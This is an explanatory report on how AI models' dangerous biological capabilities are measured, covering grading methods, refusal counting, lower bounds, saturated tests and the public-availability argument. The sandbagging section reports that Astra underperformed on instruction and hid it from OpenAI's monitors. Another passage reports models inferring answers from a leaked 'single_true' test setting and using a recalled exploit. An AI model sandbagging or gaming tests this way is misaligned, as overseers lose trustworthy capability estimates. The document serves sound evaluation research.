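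Judge models also make mistakes about plain compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models, all of which a StrongREJECT judge had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, the human labels agreed with the judge for only 1,437 replies, or 22%. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its report that the least harmful rating was the most common is consistent with the counts.) On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judge models did only slightly better than chance on average.

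Both findings make judge models look worse than they would on an ordinary mix of replies. The sample excludes the easy refusals that the StrongREJECT judge rejected, and it includes attacks with up to 10,000 attempts per request, which create many chances for false positives. Still, red teams use judge models this way. The human labels don't measure correctness either, because the labellers rated whether the model was trying to comply and could mark a reply as harmful even if its instructions would have failed.

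Judge models can also undercount compliance. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that every grader it tested with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so. On one set of replies, the measured compliance rate was 0.0%, although larger judge models and human annotators had found substantial compliance in the same set. High agreement with people can hide this failure. If 95 of 100 replies are refusals, a grader that labels everything a refusal agrees with people 95% of the time but misses all five compliant replies. Researchers can easily detect this by counting how often the grader uses each label.

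### Keyword rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, so the grader doesn't have to rely on an overall impression. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, tested one kind of rubric on chemistry procedures. Researchers build it by collecting many good answers to a task from a model with its safeguards off and listing the technical keywords that recur in them. A new answer's score is the number of these keywords it contains. Scoring then takes little effort and gives the same result every time.

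This comes closer to measuring completeness, because an answer that leaves out a whole stage will usually miss the keywords for that stage. But a procedure with its steps in an impossible order gets the same score as one in the right order, because both contain the same words. Mistakes about anything not on the list don't lower the score, and a trivial omission lowers it as much as a disastrous one.

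Kaunismaa and colleagues took good answers and had another model, GPT-4.1, plant realistic mistakes in them. The rubric caught only 10.5% of the mistakes.

They also checked how the rubric scores procedures known to be sound, taken from a chemistry journal that has published about 2,000 harmless procedures, all vetted by experts. They built a rubric for each task from answers produced by a frontier model. The published procedures contained about 40% of the rubric's keywords, no more than the answers of Llama 3.3 70B. The answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, contained 82%.

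The keywords came from a language model's answers, so the rubric partly measures how closely a text resembles what such a model would write. A published procedure may score lower because it uses a different but equally valid method, or omits details that a trained reader doesn't need. The scores therefore don't show that Claude's chemistry is twice as good as the journal's. A study that used this kind of rubric to compare a model with the published literature would be biased towards the model.

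### What a 95% score can hide

Suppose a harmless procedure has ten steps, all of which have to be right, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. A perfect rubric with one point per step would give the model an average score of 95%. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that all ten steps are right is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰, as in the earlier example of a ten-step question), so about 40 of every 100 answers would contain at least one wrong step. For 95% of the answers to be right throughout, the model would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. The share of fully correct answers also falls as procedures get longer:

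| Accuracy on each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A real rubric would raise the model's score further. In 100 answers of ten steps each, about 50 steps would be wrong. A rubric that caught 10.5% of them would catch about five, so the average score would be 99.5% instead of 95%.

The independence assumption often fails. A model may do well on one procedure and badly on another, so that its mistakes cluster in a few answers. An early mistake can also cause later ones, as when a wrong quantity in step 2 makes every later quantity wrong. Suppose 100 answers of ten steps each contain 50 wrong steps in total, for an average score of 95%. The share of fully correct answers can then be anywhere from 50%, if no answer contains more than one mistake, to 95%, if five answers are wrong at every step.

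Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model always gets nine of the ten steps right but gets the other right only half the time, its average is again 95%, but half of its answers fail.

The calculation also assumes that any mistake ruins the result. Many procedures tolerate small errors, and a user may notice and correct others. If only one mistake in five is serious, and mistakes are independent, the chance of an answer without a serious mistake is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Evaluators who mark each step can avoid these assumptions by counting the answers with no serious mistake and reporting that share next to the average.

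### Comparison with reference answers, part by part

Kaunismaa and colleagues developed anchored comparison to catch mistakes that keyword lists miss. They first collect several reference answers, called anchors, from strong models. A language model then identifies three or four subgoals common to all the anchors. For a bread recipe, these might be making the dough, letting it rise and baking it. A judge model (Gemini 2.5 Pro in their study) compares the new answer with each anchor on every subgoal, based on the accuracy of technical details, the level of detail and whether the steps fit together. The differences are averaged over all subgoals and anchors to give a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors.

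Scoring each answer takes several runs of a strong model, so this method costs more than counting keywords. The judge model also has to grade dangerous material, which an ordinary public model may refuse to do.

Anchored comparison caught 50.9% of the planted mistakes, almost five times as many as the rubric did. It also ranked the harmless procedures in a sensible order. The published ones averaged 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.6 and Llama's 0.8.

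Kaunismaa and colleagues then checked both methods against human judgement. Chemical weapons experts read 120 pairs of answers to four tasks and rated on an eight-point scale which answer in each pair would be more effective. Anchored comparison matched the experts' choice in 88% of the pairs, and the keyword rubric did so in 75%. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched their choice in 72%.

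The rubric's 75% agreement with the experts was only three percentage points above the figure for length. With 120 pairs, that is a difference of about four pairs, which could easily be chance, so the rubric may have predicted the experts' choices hardly any better than a word count. Anchored comparison did clearly better than both, though the test covered only four tasks. Any study that reports how well its scoring method agrees with experts should report the same figure for length, because longer answers tend to be better and a method can agree with experts by favoring them, without detecting a single mistake.

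Agreement about pairs also doesn't show that an answer would work, because the experts judged only which of two answers was better, and both may be useless. The anchors don't have to be correct, since they serve only as a fixed point of comparison. A score of 4 therefore means that an answer is about as good as another model's answer, which might itself fail.

Averaging over subgoals can also hide a fatal mistake. If an answer matches the anchors on three of four subgoals and gets the lowest possible mark on the fourth, it scores (4 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 3, only slightly below the anchors' 4, even though the procedure cannot work. The lowest subgoal score is therefore a better basis than the average for estimating how often answers would succeed.

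The judge model still missed about half of the planted mistakes. It can also report faults that don't exist. Kaunismaa and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over several runs and several anchors, which should cancel out random errors but not an error the judge model makes every time. A stronger judge model would probably catch more mistakes, but a study that relies on one should repeat the planted-mistake test on its own tasks. These results come from chemistry, and a language model generated the planted mistakes, which were meant to be realistic but may differ from those that models actually make.

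### Blinded expert grading

Specialists can judge whether a procedure would work, recognise an unusual but valid method, and tell a fatal mistake from a harmless one. In blinded grading, they don't know which model or test condition produced each answer, because a grader who expects the newest model to be dangerous may read its answers more generously. Graders may still recognise a model by its layout or by how often it adds warnings, so researchers can put all the answers into the same format before grading, without changing the technical content.

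The main difficulty with expert grading is the time it takes. If two graders each spend half an hour on each of 1,000 answers, the grading takes 1,000 hours, and few people have the right expertise. The answers may also contain dangerous information, so they need secure handling. Even Kaunismaa and colleagues, who needed experts to validate a scoring method, used them for only 120 pairs of answers.

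Experts can also make mistakes, such as missing a wrong value in a long text or filling a gap in the answer from their own knowledge without noticing. Because they disagree with one another, each answer needs at least two graders, and a study should report how often they agreed. Researchers can test graders the way they test a rubric, by mixing in sound published procedures and copies with planted mistakes. They can then measure how many mistakes the graders miss and how many sound procedures they reject. But an expert who only reads an answer can't catch a mistake that would show up only when someone carried out the work.

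A team that can't afford to have experts grade everything can combine them with a judge model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of the replies it passed that people confirm. This removes the false positives but takes no account of good answers that the judge rejected. To include those, the experts also need to grade a random sample of the rejected replies. If the judge passes a share r of all replies, and the experts find that a share a of the passed replies and a share b of the rejected ones are correct, then:

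estimated share of correct replies = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose the judge passes 600 of 1,000 replies. The experts grade 100 of these and find 50 correct, then grade 100 of the 400 rejected replies and find 5 correct. The estimated share of correct replies is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The judge's pass rate of 60% is almost twice as high. The experts graded 200 replies instead of 1,000.

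## Why a score is a lower bound, and on what

If a model writes a correct version of a harmless ten-step procedure in 40 of 100 tries, and the graders make no mistakes, the model can do this task roughly 40% of the time. Better prompts, tools or further training may raise that rate, so the score is a lower bound on the model's capability at the task. It isn't a lower bound on the harm the model could cause, because the task differs from anything an attacker would attempt and models sometimes get marks they haven't earned.

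OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because more prompting, further training, longer runs or different software around the model could all reveal greater capabilities.

### Settings, tools and time

Because thinking effort changes a model's scores, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance at several levels of effort instead of giving one number.

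Scores also differ between versions of a model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested several snapshots from training and a helpful-only version, which lacks safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. A helpful-only version doesn't always score higher than the ordinary one. When OpenAI asked Astra to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The highest of several scores is also partly due to luck. If five equally good snapshots each have a random error of about 2 points, the highest score will on average be 2.3 points too high. When estimating the most a model can do, it is probably better to overestimate than to underestimate.

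Extra resources can raise or lower a model's score. In Anthropic's test with the harmless gene-therapy virus, the score is the chance that the model ranks a variant that assembles properly above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.798 with only its own reasoning and 0.831 when it could also use a specialised protein model. When it instead got a large database of protein sequences and instructions to train its own protein model, it scored 0.748. A team that had tried only this last set-up would have reported a lower bound about 0.08 below the best score.

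In another Anthropic test, models design RNA sequences to score highly on a measurement they know little about. They normally have two hours of tool use. In a variant, Anthropic gave them 24 hours, a larger text allowance, and eight earlier reports on the same task with their scores. Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos Preview both benefited. Since Anthropic changed all three conditions at once, the results don't show which change helped most.

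Performance on long projects is probably the hardest to elicit. Anthropic had models plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that bind one muscle-regulating protein but not its near-identical relative. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran twice, at different effort settings. In one run, it abandoned part of the goal and then produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic cites this as evidence that Opus 5 is weaker than its test scores suggest, and as part of its case that the model does not cross CB-2.

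thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, didn't accept this. What matters is what a smart user can elicit, and no such user would let a model idle for eight hours in an expensive study without stepping in or trying again.

Thezvi seems right about a ceiling. The two runs show what an early version did without supervision, whereas CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which could supervise the model. The comparison with Mythos 5 is better evidence because both models worked under the same conditions, but it includes only three runs in total. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done these experiments at scale. It also calls getting the most scientific help out of a model "a challenging and error-prone process" even for expert researchers.

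### Further training and open weights

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer decides who may train it further. Some developers instead publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then train the refusals away and add specialised material, and the developer can't take the weights back. A score for the model as released is therefore the wrong lower bound to rely on. In worst-case testing, the developer first tries to build the most capable dangerous version that a determined group could make, then tests that version.

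Before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to perform as well as possible in biology and judged that even this version stayed below its High capability level. Such a result is still a lower bound because it depends on how hard the developer tried and on the training methods and data of the time. The weights remain available to people who will later have better methods and data.

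A closed model can also become more useful after its test. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and on 29 September extended the system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A score from a short question-and-answer test in August is weak evidence of what the model can do as part of an agent that works for days. The next model may also arrive soon. Anthropic reported VCT scores of 47% for Opus 4.8 in late May and 59% for Opus 5 eight weeks later.

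### Refusals in the score

Evaluators have to decide how to count refusals in capability tests too, as they do when they measure a jailbreak tax. If c is the share of all questions that the model gets right and r the share that it refuses, they can report any of three figures:

refusals count as wrong: c

refusals left out: c / (1 − r)

refusals count as right: c + r

OpenAI publishes the lowest and highest of these figures for Astra on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The middle column below follows from those two figures if every refusal scored zero in the lowest one.

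| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Expert level that OpenAI uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 322 questions | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 open-ended questions | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The choice can matter a lot. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and apparently declined 16. It scores well below the experts by the lowest figure but beats them by the other two.

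Counting refusals as correct answers is cautious, but it raises the score when a model refuses more. A model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training, not to new capability.

Leaving refusals out has a different weakness, in that it may inflate the score. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% on SecureBio's test about human pathogens. The older Claude Opus 4 scored higher, but it refused over 90% of the questions and was scored only on the rest. A model is unlikely to refuse at random. If it declines the more specialised questions, the ones it answers may be easier, which would raise its score.

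GPT-5.5 sometimes opened with a refusal and then gave part of the answer. On one planning task, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still earned marks. If SecureBio had scored each of those runs as zero, it would have missed help that the model gave.

Testing a model with its safeguards off avoids most of this. OpenAI did so in several of its tests for the Critical level, but for the four tests in the table it adjusted the ordinary scores.

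### Deliberate underperformance

*Sandbagging* is deliberately doing badly on a test. A model might sandbag because somebody instructed or trained it to, or because training taught it that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. Either way, the score would be a lower bound far below the model's capability, and better prompts might not raise it.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, the company's monitors could not reliably catch it. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. So far, the evidence suggests that current models don't do this unprompted, at least not openly. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of its search for sandbagging. Another Claude model flagged refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and unusually low helpfulness in test transcripts, and researchers read what it had flagged. They also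 investigated sharp drops in scores from earlier versions to later ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic thought that a subtle form, which never appears in the model's written reasoning, could easily go undetected.

Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Opus 5's use inside the company found no sandbagging. This is mildly reassuring, but a model has less reason to sandbag in ordinary office work than in a weapons test.

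Outside evaluators can run a rougher version of the check on falling scores. If a new model does worse than its predecessor on dangerous topics but better everywhere else, somebody should find out why. Opus 4.8 scored 47% on the VCT, down from 50% for Opus 4.7, but a drop that small could be chance.

### What thirty failures rule out

Red teams often report that a model never succeeded at something. How much this rules out depends on how many times they tried. Suppose a model fails at a harmless but difficult procedure in all of 30 independent attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that brings this chance down to 5%:

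(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So the model could succeed in up to 9.5% of attempts. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of attempts, gives 10%. The red team would need 299 attempts without a success to bring this upper limit below 1%.

Now suppose the true rate is 2%. The chance that 30 attempts all fail is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so a red team of this size will more often than not report no success. Someone who makes 200 attempts has a very different experience:

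1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

This person succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. A red team can find nothing even when a user eventually gets a correct answer from the same model.

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Neither is true in adaptive red-teaming, where attackers read each reply and change their approach. One discovery can raise the success rate from 2% to nearly 100%, so 30 failures before it are weak evidence about the next attempt. Thirty variations on one bad idea may also all fail for the same reason. If they carry only as much information as five independent attempts, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, instead of 9.5%.

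An average success rate can mislead too. If one request in fifty always works and the other forty-nine never do, the average is 2%, but 200 tries at a single randomly chosen request still have only a 2% chance of producing at least one success.

It is better to measure the effect of repeated attacks than to calculate it from a single rate. OpenAI tests Astra against attackers that adjust their strategy over a conversation. Astra succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks, and OpenAI reports how the result changes as n grows. The result may not hold for better attackers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many requests, a scale that is hard to match outside a large company.

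### Scores against expert baselines

Each VCT question lists between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing therefore rarely works. Tossing a coin for each statement gives the right answer to a four-statement question one time in 16, and to a ten-statement question one time in 1,024.

| Who took the VCT | When tested or reported | Score |
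|---|---|---|
| 36 virologists, average | Baseline | 22.1% |
| Virologist near the 80th percentile | Baseline | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% (OpenAI), 57.8% (SecureBio, refusals left out) |

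These scores cover the whole test, including the questions with images. They are not comparable with the higher scores in the study of jailbroken Claude models, which used only the text questions and kept the best of ten wordings.

The models scored far above the experts, and SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the test, though comparisons with individual experts are less exact because many answered only some of the questions. The ranking among the top models is much less reliable. With 322 questions and a score near 57%, chance in which questions were included gives a standard error of almost 3 points. SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 seems to cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. Comparing two models question by question could detect smaller differences, but the headline scores don't show whether Opus 5 is better at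 virology than Astra.

On ProtocolQA, the experts are still ahead. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, so the model has to write what is wrong with a protocol and how to fix it. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test, and their 80th-percentile score was 54%. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as right. Older Claude models, without a jailbreak, had scored 62–67% on the multiple-choice version. The missing options probably account for much of the difference, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models differ.

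OpenAI's own TroubleshootingBench seems to test the same skill but gives the opposite result. Experts wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves, changed any that came from publications, and introduced realistic mistakes. Astra scored 48.4%, against 36.4% for the 80th percentile of 12 experts. It did worse relative to experts on ProtocolQA, even though that test's well-known published protocols and glaring errors might be expected to favor a model. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The baselines may be part of the reason, because the 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the third-best score, and 12 other experts could easily have produced a different one. Neither test alone can show whether a model is better or worse than experts at troubleshooting.

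 Neither test alone can show whether a model is better or worse than experts at troubleshooting.

### Marks a model hasn't earned

A score is a lower bound on capability only if the test is sound. Guessing, for example, inflates multiple-choice scores. With four options, a model that scores 80% may know only about 73% of the answers and guess the rest (0.73 + 0.27/4 ≈ 0.80).

Test questions or answers can also leak into the training text, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test built on published software flaws, and OpenAI thinks leaked knowledge may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw being tested, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

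Sometimes a test's own software leaks information about the answer. One of OpenAI's protein tests gave a model five candidate proteins and required it to identify which of them bind to a target. Only one ever did, but this was supposed to be hidden from the models. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included the phrase "single_true". If only an exactly correct answer counts, a random choice among the 31 possible combinations succeeds about 3% of the time. Choosing a single candidate at random succeeds 20% of the time, so the leak could raise a model's score without any more knowledge of biology. OpenAI has retired the test.

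Errors in an answer key usually lower a strong model's score, because its correct answers are marked wrong. They can also raise the score when the model makes the same errors as the key. OpenAI saw this risk in a DNA design test that scored answers against another program's predictions instead of laboratory measurements. As models improve, it becomes harder to tell whether a high score reflects a better grasp of biology or imitation of that program's errors. OpenAI has retired this test as well.

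Automated graders can have the same kind of fault. On a test concerning the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7 of 10 cases and the generally stronger Mythos Preview in none. Anthropic thinks, plausibly, that this was mainly because its grading script penalised a reasonable approach. The result looked suspicious because the generally weaker model did better. A script that wrongly favoured the stronger model would have attracted less attention, so evaluators should also check a sample of unsurprising results.

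Even a flawless test measures only a proxy for harm. SecureBio keeps overtly hazardous material out of the VCT. Its questions also describe the problem clearly, whereas a real user has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it. Some people do worse with a model than the model does alone, and correct advice can still fail in the laboratory. A VCT score is therefore evidence only about whether answers are correct, and it sets no lower bound on success at any later step between a request and harm.

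### When every model passes

Many of these tests began as a way to rule out danger. A model that can't answer questions any capable assistant would have to answer probably can't help much with a weapon. Once every new model passes such a test, the test is *saturated* and no longer separates safe models from unsafe ones.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of new models are dangerous and that 99% of dangerous models pass the test. If only 10% of safe models pass, a passing score raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 71%. If 95% of safe models pass, the same score raises it only to about 21%.

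A test can be saturated in this sense even when scores are well below 100%. Anthropic counts a VCT score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, and the models in the table above all score more than twice that, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI says that Astra exceeds its thresholds on three of the four troubleshooting tests, and that two of those, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated. It is considering retiring both.

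Passing all the tests doesn't show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI describes its High rating for Astra as precautionary and says further laboratory studies with people could change it. Anthropic applies its CB-1 protections to new frontier models by default, and has put more work into tests for CB-2 than into better tests for CB-1.

Harder tests can rule out dangerous capabilities again for a while. OpenAI now uses four for its Critical level, three of them new, and Astra stays below the threshold on all four. For example, it scored 0.528 at predicting which variants of the gene-therapy virus will assemble, where the threshold is 0.600 and a simple program scored 0.288. But OpenAI says that thresholds for the three new tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A score below the threshold also rules out danger only if the evaluators came close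 to the best the model can do. When a model falls a few points short, a better tool or a longer run could be enough for it to reach the threshold.

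## Telling retrieval, tailoring and new knowledge apart

A correct answer may contain only what the reader could have found with a search engine, or it may save the reader a month of failed attempts without containing any new facts. Both kinds of answer would get full marks for correctness, so researchers who want to know what a model adds also have to sort its help by kind.

*Retrieval* means returning published information. *Tailoring* means fitting published information to a user's circumstances, which includes filling gaps and diagnosing failures. *New knowledge* is a correct result that nobody could have found in published sources.

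| Kind of help | Suitable test | What researchers have to control | Evidence for this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The same questions for people with the model and people with only a search engine | Time, and the skill of both groups | The search-only group finds the same answers |
| Tailoring | Questions about a gap, a constraint or a failure | Whether a search answers the question directly | A correct answer that changes when the circumstances change |
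| New knowledge | Problems whose answers nobody has published | Training data, web access and hints from the questioner | More correct answers than guessing or a simple program would give |

Equal time matters in the retrieval test because a generous limit can hide a large difference in speed. Suppose two groups, one using the model and one using search, have an hour to find out how to repair a washing machine. After ten minutes, 85% of the model group and 20% of the search group might have succeeded, but by the end of the hour 90% of each group have. The final results alone would suggest that the model adds nothing. Recording when each person reaches a correct answer avoids this problem.

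A search-only group is needed even if a researcher can find each sentence of the model's answer online. The researcher already knows what to search for, which makes the search much easier than the user's task. Finding every sentence shows that the information is public, but not that somebody who started from the question would have found it.

To test for tailoring, researchers can take a harmless published procedure and remove a detail, make an instrument unavailable, or introduce a fault and describe only the symptom. They can then change the circumstances and ask again. If the model's advice stays the same when a different instrument is missing, it is probably giving general guidance.

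OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a life-science model for approved organisations, makes a similar distinction between two troubleshooting tests. ProtocolQA is based on published protocols, so a person who finds the original can compare it with the test's version. The protocols in TroubleshootingBench are not available online. A correct answer on ProtocolQA could therefore be retrieval, while one on TroubleshootingBench is more likely to be tailoring. A third test, Labwork Bench, also uses private data and asks how changes to real laboratory protocols affect the outcome. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on it, and the general model OpenAI trained it from scored 55.8%.

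Rebuilding something from a published description is also tailoring, because papers omit details. OpenAI reports that SecureBio asked models to reproduce biological AI programs from the papers that describe them. A helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. The task demands skill, but it reproduces existing results rather than producing new knowledge.

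### A worked example

In this invented case, a published school exercise separates the dyes in black felt-tip ink. Pupils put a spot of ink near the bottom of a 15-centimetre strip of special paper and stand the strip in a little water in a tall glass tank. The water climbs the paper and carries the dyes up at different speeds.

A teacher doesn't have the paper or the tank, only jam jars 9 centimetres high. In an earlier attempt, the ink left a faint smear and the water turned grey. The teacher describes all this to a model. A colleague gets the same description and the same 15 minutes, with a search engine.

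| Part of the model's reply | What the colleague finds | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Dyes separate because water carries them at different speeds | The same explanation, in the first result | Retrieval |
| A coffee filter can replace the special paper | Several school guides with this suggestion | Retrieval |
| Cut the strips to 8 centimetres, hang them from a pencil across the jar, and compare how far each dye travels as a fraction of how far the water travels | The use of fractions, but nothing about short jars | Tailoring |
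| The water turned grey because the ink spot was below the waterline, so place it higher | A general instruction to keep the spot above the water, but no mention of grey water | Tailoring |
| On this brand of filter, the blue dye in this brand of pen will travel 0.7 times as far as the water | Nothing | Undecided until somebody tries it |

Using a coffee filter to make up for missing equipment still counts as retrieval, because other teachers had the same problem and published their solution. Diagnosing the grey water could also become retrieval if the colleague had another hour and found a forum where someone had made the same mistake. The classification depends on the time limit, so a study has to state the limit.

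The last row could be a very small piece of new knowledge. If the teacher measures 0.3, the model made the number up. If the teacher measures 0.7, the model has given a correct result that no source contained. It may still have guessed, so predictions for twenty pens would be a better test than a prediction for one.

### Does published information add risk?

Nearly everything useful in that reply was public. Developers sometimes cite public availability to argue that a model's answers about weapons add no risk. In April 2026 the New York Times reported on biosecurity experts who obtained detailed advice about biological weapons from chatbots. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world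 harm.

Other summaries of the report give only the second half of that answer. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* has the companies saying that the tools do not provide enough information to cause harm. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* quotes Alex Sanderford of Anthropic, who distinguished between "producing plausible-sounding text and giving someone what they'd need to act". This is a different claim from saying that the information is already public, because public information might be enough to act on and new knowledge might not be. Sanderford's point is about whether the user can do the work, and it could be right even if the argument from public availability is wrong.

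Spelled out, the argument from public availability has two premises:

1. Everything in the model's answer is already public.
2. Whatever is public, the user could have had anyway.

Together, these premises imply that the model adds nothing. The first premise may often be true, but the second equates information that exists somewhere with information the user has already found, recognised as correct and put together with the rest.

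Suppose somebody restoring an old radio needs twelve facts, all public but scattered over manuals and forums that contradict one another. If a searcher picks the right version of each fact 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all twelve right is 0.9¹², or about 28%. For a model that is right 97% of the time, the chance is 0.97¹², or about 69%. But for a model that is right only 85% of the time, it is about 14%, and the user would have done better to search. So the reply to the developers holds only if the model is more reliable than the user's own search, or so much quicker that the user has time to check its answers.

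Anthropic made this reply in its 2025 essay on biorisk, where it argued that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website cannot help in real time when someone runs into difficulties. Anthropic also described controlled trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures.

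Both groups could use the internet, so a difference in access to public information cannot explain this result. The result is the best evidence here against the second premise. It shows only that the plans were better on paper, not that anyone could make a weapon from them, but for written plans the claim that a model adds nothing to search looks wrong.

The transcripts behind the newspaper report are weaker evidence, because they come from experts and don't show what the same people would have found by searching. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), which reprinted the report, an AI company had hired the Stanford microbiologist David Relman to test a chatbot before its release. His session took place in the summer of 2025, so the model he tested is now more than a year old. But Relman said the chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn’t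 thought to ask it", which a search engine doesn't normally do. Users can't search for the answer to a question they don't know exists, even if the answer is public.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) report that three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions in a test case. They conclude that such models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Dialogues like these are evidence of whether a model's instructions are correct, but they don't show how much the model adds to what a user could find by searching.

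The developers' argument holds only when a complete and correct procedure is easy to find and people with a search engine find it as quickly as people with the model do. In that case, the model adds very little for that procedure. Researchers can test this by running the search-only group, since the facts being public isn't enough to establish it.

### Tests for new knowledge in the 2026 system cards

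New knowledge matters most for CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic's two automated CB-2 tests for Claude Opus 5 consist of harmless tasks that use unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene-therapy viruses.

For the RNA design task, Anthropic gave the model sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement, but did not tell it where the sequences came from or what the measurement was. The model had to predict the scores of further sequences, which Dyno kept back, and design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Since no publication contains the answers, a model can succeed only by finding patterns in the data.

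Dyno had given the same task to 57 people since 2018, all from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the American labour market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model made eight attempts with two hours of tool use, and Dyno graded people and models by the same rubric. Anthropic set two thresholds in advance for a model's average score: the 75th percentile of the human participants, which about 14 of the 57 people exceeded, and the best human score.

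Opus 5 passed the lower mark for both prediction and design. Anthropic does not claim that the model's average passed the higher one. On an additional measure, which covers only predictions for the highest-scoring sequences, one of the model's eight attempts beat the best person. The average is better evidence than this single result, because a lucky attempt affects it less. Even if the eight attempts had been no better than eight more people from the same pool, the chance that one of them would come first among all 65 would have been 8/65, or about 12%.

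Some of the 57 people in the human comparison may have taken the test years ago with poorer software, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with specialists who use today's tools.

In the longer variant with eight earlier reports, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure. The human results cannot be compared with the models' results on this variant because the participants never saw earlier attempts.

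In the other test, which used a harmless gene-therapy virus, the model knew what it was analyzing. It had no measurements for any of the 1,000 variants, no internet access, and only one chance to submit its predictions. To pass, it had to use its own reasoning to beat a simple application of ESM-2, an existing program that models proteins. Opus 5 passed. This shows that the model can outperform a basic tool, but not how it compares with a biologist, because the test had no human baseline.

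In the versions where the models trained their own program, some of the public data they received was potentially misleading. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both noticed the problem, but Opus 5 corrected for it more consistently and made better predictions. Noticing and correcting for such data is closer to scientific judgement than recalling a fact is, although textbooks do teach how to spot bad data.

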